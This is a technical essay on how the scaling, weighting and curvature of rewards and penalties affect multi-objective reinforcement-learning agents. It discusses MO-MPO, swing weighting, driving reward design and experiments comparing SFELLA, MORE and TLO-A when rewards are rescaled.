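The advantage was largest where objectives conflicted or had very different scales. On a task with three compatible rewards of similar size, both methods performed about equally well. High limits made learning unstable and low ones made it slow, so the researchers usually chose values between 0.001 and 0.1.

### MO-MPO takes its scale from experience

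MO-MPO avoids units by measuring each objective against its own variation. When the limits are small, a standard approximation gives

$$\eta_k \approx \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the typical standard deviation of $Q_k$ across the actions that the agent might take. Dividing by $\eta_k$ is therefore almost the same as dividing by a standard deviation and multiplying by a weight of $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$. The 2020 paper itself describes the method as a kind of adaptive normalization that works for any preference. *MO-GRPO (2025)* more openly normalizes each objective, to stop differences in scale from unbalancing the training.

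Suppose the agent is equally likely to cool or eat, has limits of 0.01 for both variables, and only ever meets one state. The improved policy for temperature cools with a probability of 57%, and the one for glucose eats with a probability of 57%. Their average is still 50% for each action, whether the fever is 1 °C or 5 °C. With many states, a severe fever has more effect than a mild one, because the algorithm uses the same $\eta_k$ in every state. But the severity counts only relative to the temperature problems the agent usually meets. A harmless variable with small rewards has as much influence overall as a dangerous one, unless the designer gives it a smaller limit.

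Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced the DiME algorithm in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*. Like MO-MPO, DiME computes an improved policy for each objective, but it combines them using ordinary weights to express the designer's preferences. The researchers consider these weights easier to interpret than limits on divergence. They add that DiME is scale-invariant only if the step that produces the improved policies is, for example when that step adjusts $\eta_k$ to meet a limit. With a fixed $\eta_k$, multiplying a reward by 20 would make its improved policy much more extreme. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (2023) kept MO-MPO's limits and used them to balance a task against imitation of existing policies.

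Developers of language models now use a similar method, training a specialist model for each skill or reward and then teaching a single student model from all of them. *SMOPD* (2026) combines such specialists at every token (a word or piece of a word). Combining policies instead of rewards doesn't by itself remove differences in scale, though. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), each prompt goes to the specialist for its subject. The feedback on following instructions was several times more spread out than the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's training. Rescaling each subject's feedback by its measured spread improved the result. Fixed weights close to the measured ones did about as well, so the weights didn't need to be continually recomputed.

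### What each rule needs in place of a unit

| Rule | What the designer must supply | Main weakness for set-point variables |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviations | Exponents for importance | Ignores other variables once one is on target |
| Product of safety margins | A limit for each variable | Breaks down beyond the limits |
| Logarithm of value over set point | True zeros, and set points that can serve as scales | Treats equal percentage changes as equally bad |
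| Worst deviation | A common scale of severity | Depends on units without that scale |
| Priority order | An order, and usually thresholds | Lower priorities hardly count without thresholds |
| Sum of ranks | A fixed list of options | Ignores how severe a deviation is |
| MO-MPO | A limit on each objective's influence, and representative experience | Judges severity only against the variable's own history |

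Some rules that do not depend on units need information that is easier to supply than a tolerance. A manufacturer may know the temperature at which a motor fails but not how bad a deviation of 5 °C is, and a hospital may have a clear order of priorities for emergencies. In such cases, a rule based on limits or priorities uses knowledge that people already have.

When no single rule has a good justification, Welsch suggests computing many indices with different normalizations and aggregation rules, and checking how often they agree. For the patient, the product of deviations favours eating, as does the product of margins with a temperature limit of 5 °C. With a limit of 3 °C, the product of margins favours cooling, as do the tolerances of 0.5 °C and 1 mmol/L. Because these results disagree, the designer's next question for a physician is how dangerous a fever of 39 °C is compared with a glucose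 level of 3 mmol/L.

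## The case for calibrating scales against a common outcome or stated trade-offs

The simplest way to compare the danger of a fever with that of low glucose is to ask an expert. On this view, no scale is neutral, because every scale sets a trade-off between the variables, whether or not anyone chose it. For example, if the set points are 37 °C and 5 mmol/L, tolerances of 0.5 °C and 1 mmol/L imply that a temperature of 38 °C is exactly as bad as a glucose level of 3 mmol/L, since each is two tolerances from its set point. A physician who gave the tolerances separately may not have noticed this and might well object to it.

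Suppose the physician, asked directly, answers that 3 mmol/L is as bad as 39 °C. With squared deviations, the weights must then satisfy

$$w_T \times 2^2 = w_G \times 2^2$$

so a squared degree counts as much as a squared mmol/L. Cooling by 1 °C removes 3 from the drive and eating removes 3.75, so the agent eats, whereas with the separately stated tolerances it cooled. The answer doesn't depend on units, because it compares two states of a patient.

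### Swing weighting

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, have a standard way of asking such questions. They usually score an option $a$ with

$$v(a) = \sum_i k_i\, v_i(a)$$

where $v_i$ runs from 0 at the worst level of variable $i$ to 1 at the best, and $k_i$ is its weight. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, asked people to imagine every variable at its worst level and say which they would rather improve to its best. The move from worst to best is a swing. In swing weighting, the most valuable swing typically gets 100 points, the person rates the others against it, and dividing by the total gives the weights.

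A swing weight is meaningful only for the range it was set for. Suppose the designer asks the physician to compare a change in temperature from 39 to 37 °C with a change in glucose from 3 to 5 mmol/L. The physician considers the two swings equally valuable, so each gets a weight of 50%. The designer then learns that glucose can fall to 2 mmol/L and extends the range, which increases the glucose swing from 2 to 3 mmol/L. With squared deviations, the new swing is worth 2.25 times as much as the old one, so the weights should become 69% for glucose and 31% for temperature.

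If the designer leaves the weights at 50%, the agent switches from eating to cooling, because eating removes 0.5 × 3.75/9 = 0.21 from the drive and cooling removes 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.38. Extending the range has made each mmol/L count for less, although the physician's opinion hasn't changed. With the corrected weights, eating removes 0.29 and cooling 0.23, so the agent eats.

### People adjust too little

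Experiments suggest that people often fail to adjust their weights enough when the ranges of the outcomes change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) varied these ranges and compared a direct method, in which people state ratios of importance, with a regression procedure. People adjusted too little under both, though the regression procedure came closer to the correct adjustment.

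Von Nitzsch and Weber measured how much people adjust weights when ranges change. Their range sensitivity index is 1 if people change the weights as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't change them at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean in a 2005 study. In a 1976 experiment, college students judged other students' performance from midterm and final grades, and varying the range of grades had no effect on the weights.

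How much people account for a variable's range when weighting it depends on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Gregory Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare differences in one variable with differences in another.

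An index of 0.62 can still be too low. In Monat's example, a buyer choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900 gives price a weight of 70%, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. Apart from price, the Accord is best on every criterion and the Cavalier is worst or joint worst. Min-max scaling from 0 to 10 turns the $200 price difference into the full ten points, so the Cavalier wins with 7 points to the Accord's 3. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) Fully adjusted weights put the Accord ahead by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

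Monat proposes fixing each range by what the buyer considers very good and very bad, regardless of the options on offer, and then using ordinary importance weights. Monat doubts that swing weights belong with such fixed scales, because the combination seems to correct for range twice. That would happen only if the question used to elicit the weights assumed a different range from the scoring formula. Fixed ranges also suit a regulating agent, because its options keep changing.

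### Testing the trade-offs in a driving reward

A designer can also work out the trade-offs that an existing reward function implies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published reward functions that combine progress, collisions, comfort and other terms. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation.

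The first test in "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher.

The second test adds a successful trip and asks how much risk the reward function accepts. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, the agent is indifferent between parking and driving at the success probability $p$ that satisfies

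$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with rewards of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. The formula gives $p = 5/6$, so the agent prefers driving to parking as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in six, even though the rewards look cautious. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this threshold is one crash every 55 km.

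Knox and colleagues compared such distances with rough estimates for human drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still count as acceptable. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing game. The teams had mostly not chosen these trade-offs deliberately. All eight that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

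Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent's driving gets better, or start with an agent that already drives reasonably well.

### Driving rewards since 2025

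*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives an agent a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets it continue after a collision. An agent that crashes once and still arrives earns 0.25, which is better than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Even if every crash prevented arrival, driving would score better than staying parked unless the agent crashed on more than 57% of trips. These numbers would be alarming in a real car, but the agents drive only in simulation, so the penalty need not meet the standards of a real road.

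In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a stretch of driving scores −5 if the car collides with anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. This makes the two events equally bad, a judgement that a passenger or a regulator could easily check. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) sets weights by "task priorities", with 0.8 for keeping a safe distance and 0.2 each for progress and an auxiliary term. The distance term falls from 1 to 0 as an error grows from zero to a reference size. The range problem arises here too, because doubling that reference size would change how much each metre of error lowers the score, even with the weight still at 0.8.

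The designer can also postpone choosing the weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains agents with randomly drawn weights, including a collision weight between 0 and 3, and gives the agents these weights as an input. Someone still has to choose the weights when the agent is deployed, but can change them without retraining it.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) offers some evidence that exact calibration matters less than this view suggests. Varying the reward weights of its driving planner had only a minor effect on benchmark performance, while removing whole terms hurt it more. Roughly correct weights may well be good enough, as was true of tolerances. But a benchmark score can stay the same even when the trade-off the weights imply between a rare crash and other outcomes changes a great deal.

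### Survival as a common currency

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, which gives biologists a candidate for the common outcome against which to calibrate every scale. In *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins use reproductive value, which in the simplest case is the number of surviving offspring an animal can expect from now on. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* stresses that a common currency has to show how much better one option is than another on a single scale, not just which is better.

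Their example is a vole deciding whether to leave cover for food while a predator may be near. Let $V_1$ be its reproductive value if it eats and survives, $V_0$ its value if it stays hidden, and $z$ the probability that the predator kills it. It should come out if

$$V_1 - V_0 > zV_1$$

Suppose food would raise a hungry vole's expected offspring from 4.8 to 5, but coming out to feed carries a 2% risk of death. The vole gains 0.2 expected offspring from the food and loses 0.1 to the risk, so it should come out. A well-fed vole facing the same risk should stay hidden if food would raise its expected offspring only from 5.85 to 5.9, because it would gain 0.05 and lose about 0.12. How much danger a meal is worth depends on how each affects expected offspring, and it changes with the animal's reserves.

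In the 1970s the ethologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland applied this kind of reasoning to animals with several bodily needs. McFarland and Alasdair Houston developed it in their 1981 book, *Quantitative Ethology*. McFarland later used quadratic costs to model how robots choose between behaviours, according to Mattias Wahde's 2007 course text, *Utility and rational decision-making*.

### Why the weight is a curvature

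The risk of death gives a reason for squaring deviations and also supplies the weights. Let $m(\mathbf{d})$ be an animal's risk of death per hour when its deviations are $\mathbf{d} = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$. If $m$ is smooth, then for small deviations

$$m(\mathbf{d}) \approx m(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_i m_i\, d_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j m_{ij}\, d_i d_j$$

where $m_i$ is the slope of the risk in variable $i$ at the set point and $m_{ij}$ are its second derivatives there. If the risk is lowest at the set point, every slope $m_i$ is zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction would reduce the risk. If the danger of one variable also doesn't depend on the others, the terms with $i \neq j$ vanish, leaving

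$$m(\mathbf{d}) \approx m(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_i \frac{m_{ii}}{2}\, d_i^2$$

This is a weighted sum of squared deviations. The weight of each variable is half its curvature $m_{ii}$, which measures how sharply the risk bends upwards on either side of the set point. Every term is a risk of death per hour, so the terms can be added whatever units the variables are measured in.

Suppose a deviation of 1 °C adds 2 deaths per million patients per hour, and one of 1 mmol/L adds 3. Cooling the patient from 39 to 38 °C then removes 2 × 3 = 6 deaths per million per hour, and eating removes 3 × 3.75 = 11.25, so the agent eats. The designer can also turn these figures into tolerances by choosing a reference risk $\rho$ and finding the deviation that adds it:

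$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{m_{ii}}}$$

For a reference risk of one per million per hour, the tolerances are 0.71 °C and 0.58 mmol/L. These deviations are equally harmful, whereas the maximum acceptable values in Bryson's rule may come from experts with different degrees of harm in mind.

The curvature is harder to measure than to derive. Small deviations add so little risk that only very large studies could detect it. Patients with a fever also usually have an infection that is dangerous in itself, and cooling them would not remove that risk.

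### Lethal limits and interactions

The approximation only holds near the set point. Suppose the extra risk from a deviation $d$ with a lethal limit $L$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-(d/L)^2} - 1$$

Close to the set point, this is almost exactly $(d/L)^2$. Halfway to the limit it is a third larger than $(d/L)^2$, at 90% it is five times as large, and at 99% it is 50 times as large. An agent that relied on the curvature at the set point would therefore underestimate the danger most near the limit.

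Some risks have no useful curvature. McNamara and colleagues describe an animal that forages by day and needs a certain energy reserve at dusk to survive the night. They simplify by giving it a reproductive value of zero at or below that reserve and the same positive value anywhere above it. One more seed can raise that value from zero to its maximum for an animal just short of the threshold but adds nothing for one well above it, so no fixed weight can represent both cases.

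Variables can also make each other more dangerous. Dehydration makes overheating worse, for instance, because an animal needs water to sweat. Suppose the extra risk, in deaths per million per hour, is

$$2T^2 + 3W^2 + 4TW$$

where $T$ is the excess temperature in °C and $W$ is the water deficit in litres. For an animal that is 2 °C too hot but has enough water, cooling by 1 °C removes 6. With a deficit of 2 litres it removes 14, so an agent with separate weights would miss more than half the benefit. The designer can keep the term in $TW$, but it has to come from knowledge of joint harm. The correlations behind Mahalanobis distance only show which deviations tend to occur together.

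### Are people's answers reliable enough?

The experiments on ranges are the best evidence against asking people for trade-offs, but they may overstate the problem. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have plausible ranges in mind and that a fairly spurious change in the options won't alter their weights. A physician asked how important temperature is may be thinking of the fevers that patients commonly have. That is sensible, but the designer still has to find out which range the physician meant. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found no advantage in weights based on people's intuitive ranges.

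Another reply is to ask for upper and lower bounds instead of exact numbers, as in the version of swing weighting developed by Troffaes and Sahlin (2017). *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) used their method in a study of an invasive species. The analysts questioned one expert twice, used the second set of answers, and turned the expert's comparisons into inequalities that limit the possible weights. They could then calculate the best and worst expected result for each option.

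For the patient, the agent may need only bounds on the trade-off. It should eat if a glucose level of 3 mmol/L is as bad as a fever above about 38.8 °C, so a physician's estimate that the equivalent fever is between 39 and 40 °C is enough to settle the choice. An estimate between 38.5 and 39.5 °C would not settle it, and the designer would then know to ask whether the equivalent fever is above or below about 38.8 °C.

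Feedback can also help people choose weights. Muslimani and colleagues' metric measures how well a reward function's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested it with 11 practitioners who were tuning a reward for a simulated spacecraft landing. The reward had eight terms, whose standard weights are on very different scales. An expert had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see how their weights scored both landings, but only six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and the results within them varied widely, so the size of the benefit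 is uncertain.

### Agents without an agreed outcome

A delivery robot doesn't reproduce, and its owner, its customers and the pedestrians it passes may want different things from it. Even for animals, reproduction is only a clear common outcome in the surroundings where they evolved. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, notes that in artificial environments, what an animal's behaviour maximizes may bear little resemblance to fitness. Studies of farmed mink measure how much the animals value an activity by making them push open a weighted door to reach it. An experimenter can learn how much effort mink will trade for the activity without knowing how it helps them reproduce.

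Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a substitute for fitness and valuing non-financial outcomes by what people would pay for them. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Wahde points out that people who refuse to put a price on a life still accept a small risk of death whenever they drive somewhere to save time. Using money leaves open whose willingness to pay should count, and Knox and colleagues admit that the penalties for breaking traffic laws, which include fines, lost time and prison, have no obvious common unit.

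Stated trade-offs require only a person with the authority to make them, not an agreed final outcome. If the robot's owner accepts ten minutes of delay to avoid an hour of running the motor 10 °C too hot, the designer can use that exchange rate without knowing whether the owner was thinking of repair bills or reputation.

### The number of comparisons

If the penalties for ten variables simply add up, the designer can compare every variable with the same reference variable and needs only nine exchange rates, rather than one for each of the 45 pairs. A few further comparisons can check that the rates are consistent. If 1 °C is worth 2 mmol/L, and 2 mmol/L is worth half a litre of water, then 1 °C should be worth half a litre. Interactions are harder to handle because any of the 45 pairs might need its own term, and a designer would have to rely on expert knowledge to pick out the few that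 matter.

*Utility and rational decision-making* notes that assigning utilities to behaviours by hand becomes unmanageable once a robot has more than a few. Exchange rates avoid some of this work because they apply to outcomes rather than behaviours. The designer sets the value of a degree of motor temperature once, and the agent works out how each behaviour would change that temperature.

Tuning the weights directly is still laborious. Practitioners in the landing study adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the agreement score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. These choices are simpler than explicit questions about exchange rates, but the resulting trade-offs are harder to see. Knox and colleagues suggest also applying their tests to learned reward functions, so a designer could still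 calculate how many crashes it would take for one to score driving below leaving the car parked.

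## Whether curved penalties, thresholds or separate learners reduce sensitivity to scale

Stating tolerances, collecting data and questioning experts all take effort, so it would help if an agent could be designed to work with rough scales. A steeply rising penalty might make the agent attend to any variable that drifts far enough, even if its scale is wrong. Designers have also tried thresholds and separate learners for each variable.

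### How each penalty shape responds to rescaling

An agent's choice depends on the marginal value of a correction, which is how much the penalty falls when the agent reduces a deviation slightly. Suppose a change of unit or a mistaken tolerance multiplies every deviation $d$ by $k$. The penalty $f(d)$ becomes $f(kd)$, and the marginal value changes from $f'(d)$ to $k f'(kd)$. The table shows the effect on four penalty shapes. The last two columns use a deviation of 2, with $k = 1.8$ for switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit and $k = 18$ for switching from mmol/L to mg/dL.

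| Penalty | Marginal value is multiplied by | $k = 1.8$ | $k = 18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $d$ | $k$ | 1.8 | 18 |
| Squared, $d^2$ | $k^2$ | 3.24 | 324 |
| Exponential, $e^d - 1$ | $k e^{(k-1)d}$ | 8.9 | about $10^{16}$ |
| Logarithmic, $\ln(1+d)$ | $k(1+d)/(1+kd)$ | 1.17 | 1.46 |

Steeper penalties make the agent's choice more sensitive to scale. For the patient with a fever of 2 °C and a glucose shortage of 2 mmol/L, under an exponential penalty, cooling by 1 °C removes 4.7 from the drive and eating removes 5.7, so the agent eats. With temperature in Fahrenheit, the same cooling removes 30.5, more than five times as much as eating, so the agent cools the patient instead. Squared deviations gave the same reversal, but cooling then removed only 2.6 times as much as eating.

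The logarithm is the exception because $\ln(1+kd)$ is close to $\ln k + \ln d$ when $kd$ is large, and the constant $\ln k$ drops out of every comparison, as it does when an agent multiplies deviations. But a logarithm poorly represents most kinds of harm. With $k = 1$ and a set point of 37 °C, cooling from 39 to 38 °C is worth 0.41 but cooling from 42 to 41 °C is worth only 0.18, so the agent would have less reason to treat a fever as it got worse.

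Steep penalties help in one way, by limiting how far a variable can drift before the agent responds. Suppose a correctly scaled agent starts to correct a variable at a deviation of 2, where the correction becomes worth more than the agent's other options. If a mistake makes every deviation look a tenth of its proper size, an agent with squared penalties waits until the deviation reaches 200, and one with exponential penalties waits until 43. With a linear penalty, the marginal value is the same at every deviation, so an agent that ignores a small deviation will ignore a large one too. A limit of 43 is much better than 200, but it is still far too large if the variable is a patient's temperature in degrees.

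With exponential penalties, unlike linear and squared ones, the designer has to get the overall size of the tolerances right as well as their ratio. Suppose one action would leave two variables 3 and 0 tolerances from their set points, and another would leave them both 2 tolerances away. Squared penalties favour the second action, with a total of 8 against 9 for the first, and multiplying both tolerances by ten doesn't change the ranking. Exponential penalties also favour the second action, with 12.8 against 19.1, but with both tolerances ten times as large, they favour the first, with 0.35 against 0.44.

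The same setting appears in reinforcement learning as a sharpness parameter. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) describes a "soft" minimum of several objectives, which approaches their average at low sharpness and the worst of them at high sharpness. In an exponential formula, doubling the sharpness has the same effect on the ranking as doubling every deviation.

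With the most sharply curved penalties, the agent considers only the worst variable, and it needs a common scale to tell which one that is. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) face the same problem in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, where a single predictor serves several groups of people. Absolute errors may not be comparable because some groups are harder to predict than others. They therefore measure each group's improvement over a baseline as a share of the possible improvement. This normalizes the errors rather than changing the penalty's curve.

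### SFELLA, MORE and TLO-A

The most direct experimental test of curved rewards under rescaling is an early, small-scale one by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. Their main proposal, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms the value $X$ of each objective and adds the results:

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} \ln(X+1) & X > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-X} & X \le 0 \end{cases}$$

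Here larger values of $X$ are better. SFELLA applies a logarithm to gains, so each further gain counts for less, and an exponential to losses, so each further loss counts for more. Because a deviation from a set point is a loss, SFELLA applies the exponential to it, which is the shape most sensitive to scale.

SFELLA builds on MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), which Matthias Rolf proposed in 2020. MORE uses $-e^{-X}$ for both gains and losses. Its value never rises above zero, so a large gain adds almost nothing. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) uses a later version, C-MORE, to balance an agent's curiosity against more urgent needs.

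The main competitor in the experiments was TLO-A, a thresholded lexicographic ordering that Peter Vamplew and colleagues designed to avoid side effects. TLO-A first compares actions on an "alignment" objective, which penalizes side effects. It treats all alignment values above a threshold as equally good, then chooses among tied actions by the "primary" objective, which rewards finishing the task.

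Smith and colleagues used four tasks on small grids:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. If it holds two at once, it may drop one, which breaks.
- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes more steps.
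- In Doors, the agent can take a long corridor or a short cut through doors, which it should close behind it.

The team measured performance with a score hidden from the agent. The score combined the primary reward with penalties for lasting side effects, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 without learning. The team repeated every condition 100 times. They first used the original rewards, then multiplied either the primary or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

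### What happened when the rewards changed scale

The table gives the average hidden score during learning for SFELLA, TLO-A and a plain sum of the two rewards.

| Rescaling | Rule | BreakableBottles | Doors | Sokoban | UnbreakableBottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFELLA | 6.54 | 4.38 | −10.29 | 27.99 |
| None | TLO-A | 1.81 | 3.87 | 10.76 | 27.09 |
| None | Plain sum | 1.48 | −0.47 | −14.97 | 28.76 |
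| Primary × 100 | SFELLA | 6.40 | 4.17 | −10.97 | 27.85 |
| Primary × 100 | TLO-A | 1.81 | 3.85 | 10.82 | 27.08 |
| Primary × 100 | Plain sum | 1.35 | −0.58 | −14.97 | 28.71 |
| Alignment × 100 | SFELLA | −3.49 | 2.73 | 3.76 | 18.67 |
| Alignment × 100 | TLO-A | −0.48 | 2.82 | 10.49 | 14.60 |
| Alignment × 100 | Plain sum | 6.05 | 3.95 | 10.86 | 27.42 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA did better than TLO-A in three tasks, mostly because it learned faster. After learning, the two scored about the same in those tasks. SFELLA did far worse in Sokoban, where it scored 4.36 after learning and TLO-A scored 40.

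Multiplying the primary reward by 100 hardly affected SFELLA, as expected from the logarithm. Reaching the goal in Sokoban or Doors is worth 50 points, and at that size this scaling changes the marginal value of a further gain by only about 2%.

Alignment rewards are mostly losses, so they fall on the exponential side. When the team rescaled them, SFELLA beat TLO-A in 5 of 16 cases by the paper's count and lost in 2. A sixth win was significant only at a less strict level. Both losses came when the alignment reward was 100 times its original size, which turns even a slight risk of a side effect into an enormous penalty. Most of the other cases showed no significant difference.

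This explains why the paper seems to contradict itself. In the abstract, Smith and colleagues report that SFELLA showed "relative robustness improvements against changes in objective scale", but in the discussion they call the finding contrary to their hypothesis about scaling. The abstract's claim fits the results for the primary reward, where SFELLA beat TLO-A in 10 of 16 rescaled cases and lost in 5. They had hypothesized that TLO-A would perform worse when the alignment reward no longer matched its threshold, and that SFELLA would be less affected, but the evidence was mixed. They suggest that a threshold can limit the damage from outsized rewards, because TLO-A ignores any further change once the threshold is met.

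Even when the primary reward was rescaled, SFELLA's only advantage over TLO-A was that it learned faster. TLO-A uses the primary reward only to break ties, so multiplying that reward by any positive number does not change how it ranks actions. After learning, TLO-A's scores were almost identical at all five scales.

### A plain sum with better weights

The comparison with the plain sum supports curved rewards less than it first appears to. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, an earlier version of the study, mention that the hidden score counts one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of the primary reward, depending on the task. The plain sum gave the two units equal weight, so it was badly scaled from the start, and multiplying the alignment reward by 10 or 100 brought it closer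 to the trade-off used in the score.

In Doors, where leaving a door open carries a 10-point penalty, the plain sum did best with the alignment reward multiplied by 10, scoring 5.75 during learning. In Sokoban, where a box in the corner touches two walls and carries a 50-point penalty, the plain sum scored −14.95 with a factor of 10 and 10.86 with a factor of 100. With that factor, it beat SFELLA and TLO-A in all four tasks during learning, and after learning its score was the best or close to the best in each. In Sokoban, the plain sum with a suitable weight did better than SFELLA without one.

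None of the rules worked well when the alignment reward was far too small. With that reward divided by 100, SFELLA, TLO-A, the plain sum and a rule with squared penalties all scored 25 in Doors and −4 in Sokoban, where the best scores were 43 and 40. An agent would get these scores by leaving two doors open in Doors and pushing the box into the corner in Sokoban. A steep curve doesn't help at this scale because the losses are so small that they fall on its nearly straight part. TLO-A fails because every violation now lies within its threshold.

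For a plain sum, dividing the alignment reward by 100 is equivalent to multiplying the primary reward by 100, since only their ratio matters. The measured scores for the two changes agree to within chance variation. SFELLA, however, scored 1.38 in BreakableBottles with the smaller alignment reward and 6.40 with the larger primary reward, so knowing the right ratio would not be enough to configure it.

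Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for inputs that mostly lie between −3 and 3, as z-scores do, but the rewards in their tasks varied much more widely. The 2021 version included a scaling factor for each objective in its formula but left all the factors at 1. In both versions, they suggest that future work scale each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. For a regulated variable, the distance from zero would be the distance from the set point.

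### Thresholds still have units

Thresholds have a clear advantage over penalty weights because people can understand them. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) makes this argument about algorithms that should not discriminate. With a soft constraint, the user chooses a weight $\lambda$ for the discrimination penalty, and the weight's effect depends on the data. The user can instead set a limit $\epsilon$ on the difference in average prediction error, which is on the same scale as the errors. In the paper's experiments, soft constraints with large $\lambda$ could still produce predictors that discriminated significantly when data were scarce.

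For a regulating agent, the equivalent would be a limit such as 0.5 °C. Like a stated tolerance, this is easier to check than an abstract weight, but the results for TLO-A show that the limit still has to match the scale of the readings.

Thresholds can also stall an agent, whereas a continuous penalty always leaves it some reason to finish the task. In BreakableBottles, early exploration sometimes left a TLO-A agent holding two bottles, and it stopped making progress because every way of finishing risked dropping one and breaching the threshold. In some runs, its primary score levelled off at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000.

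To test whether this smoothness explained SFELLA's faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded one objective's values to multiples of a step size before applying the curve. Rounding usually lowered the score. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA scored 6.61 with alignment steps of 0.01, 4.08 with steps of 1 and 1.39 with steps of 100. Rounding the primary objective to steps of 1 did little harm, but steps of 100 lowered the score to −40.38. UnbreakableBottles was a partial exception, since coarser alignment values raised the score slightly, from 27.94 to 28.77 at a step of 1. A dropped bottle does no lasting harm in that task, so ignoring small risks is sensible.

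A rounding step also has a unit. With a step of 1, a glucose shortage of 0.4 mmol/L rounds to zero, but the same shortage written as 7.2 mg/dL rounds to 7. Rounding creates a dead band whose width depends on the unit the designer chooses. SFELLA performed so badly in Sokoban with the original reward scales that the team had to look for better ones before testing it there.

### When a larger reward attracts less effort

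The third experiment is closer to homeostasis. Smith and colleagues first repeated Rolf's test, in which an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile and loses some of one resource while collecting the other. An agent using a plain sum settled on a single resource. Agents using MORE and SFELLA divided their time between the two, because both curves raise the penalty more steeply as a shortage grows. This benefit of curvature is separate from the question of scale.

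The team then added a tile with gold, which never runs down. Each step on the tile used 0.09 units of drink and 0.018 units of food. They doubled the gold per step repeatedly, from 0.1 to 1.6 units, while keeping the amounts of drink and food used the same. At 0.1, both agents spent less than 0.1% of their time on the tile. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and MORE spent 40. SFELLA's visits rose with the gold per step and then levelled off, while MORE's rose until it was between 0.2 and 0.4 units, then fell.

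A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each visit yields $g$ units of gold and has a fixed cost $c$. After $n$ visits, another one is worth about $g e^{-ng}$ under MORE and $g/(1+ng)$ under SFELLA. Setting these equal to the cost gives the number of visits at which the agent stops:

$$n_{\text{MORE}} = \frac{\ln(g/c)}{g}, \qquad n_{\text{SFELLA}} = \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{g}$$

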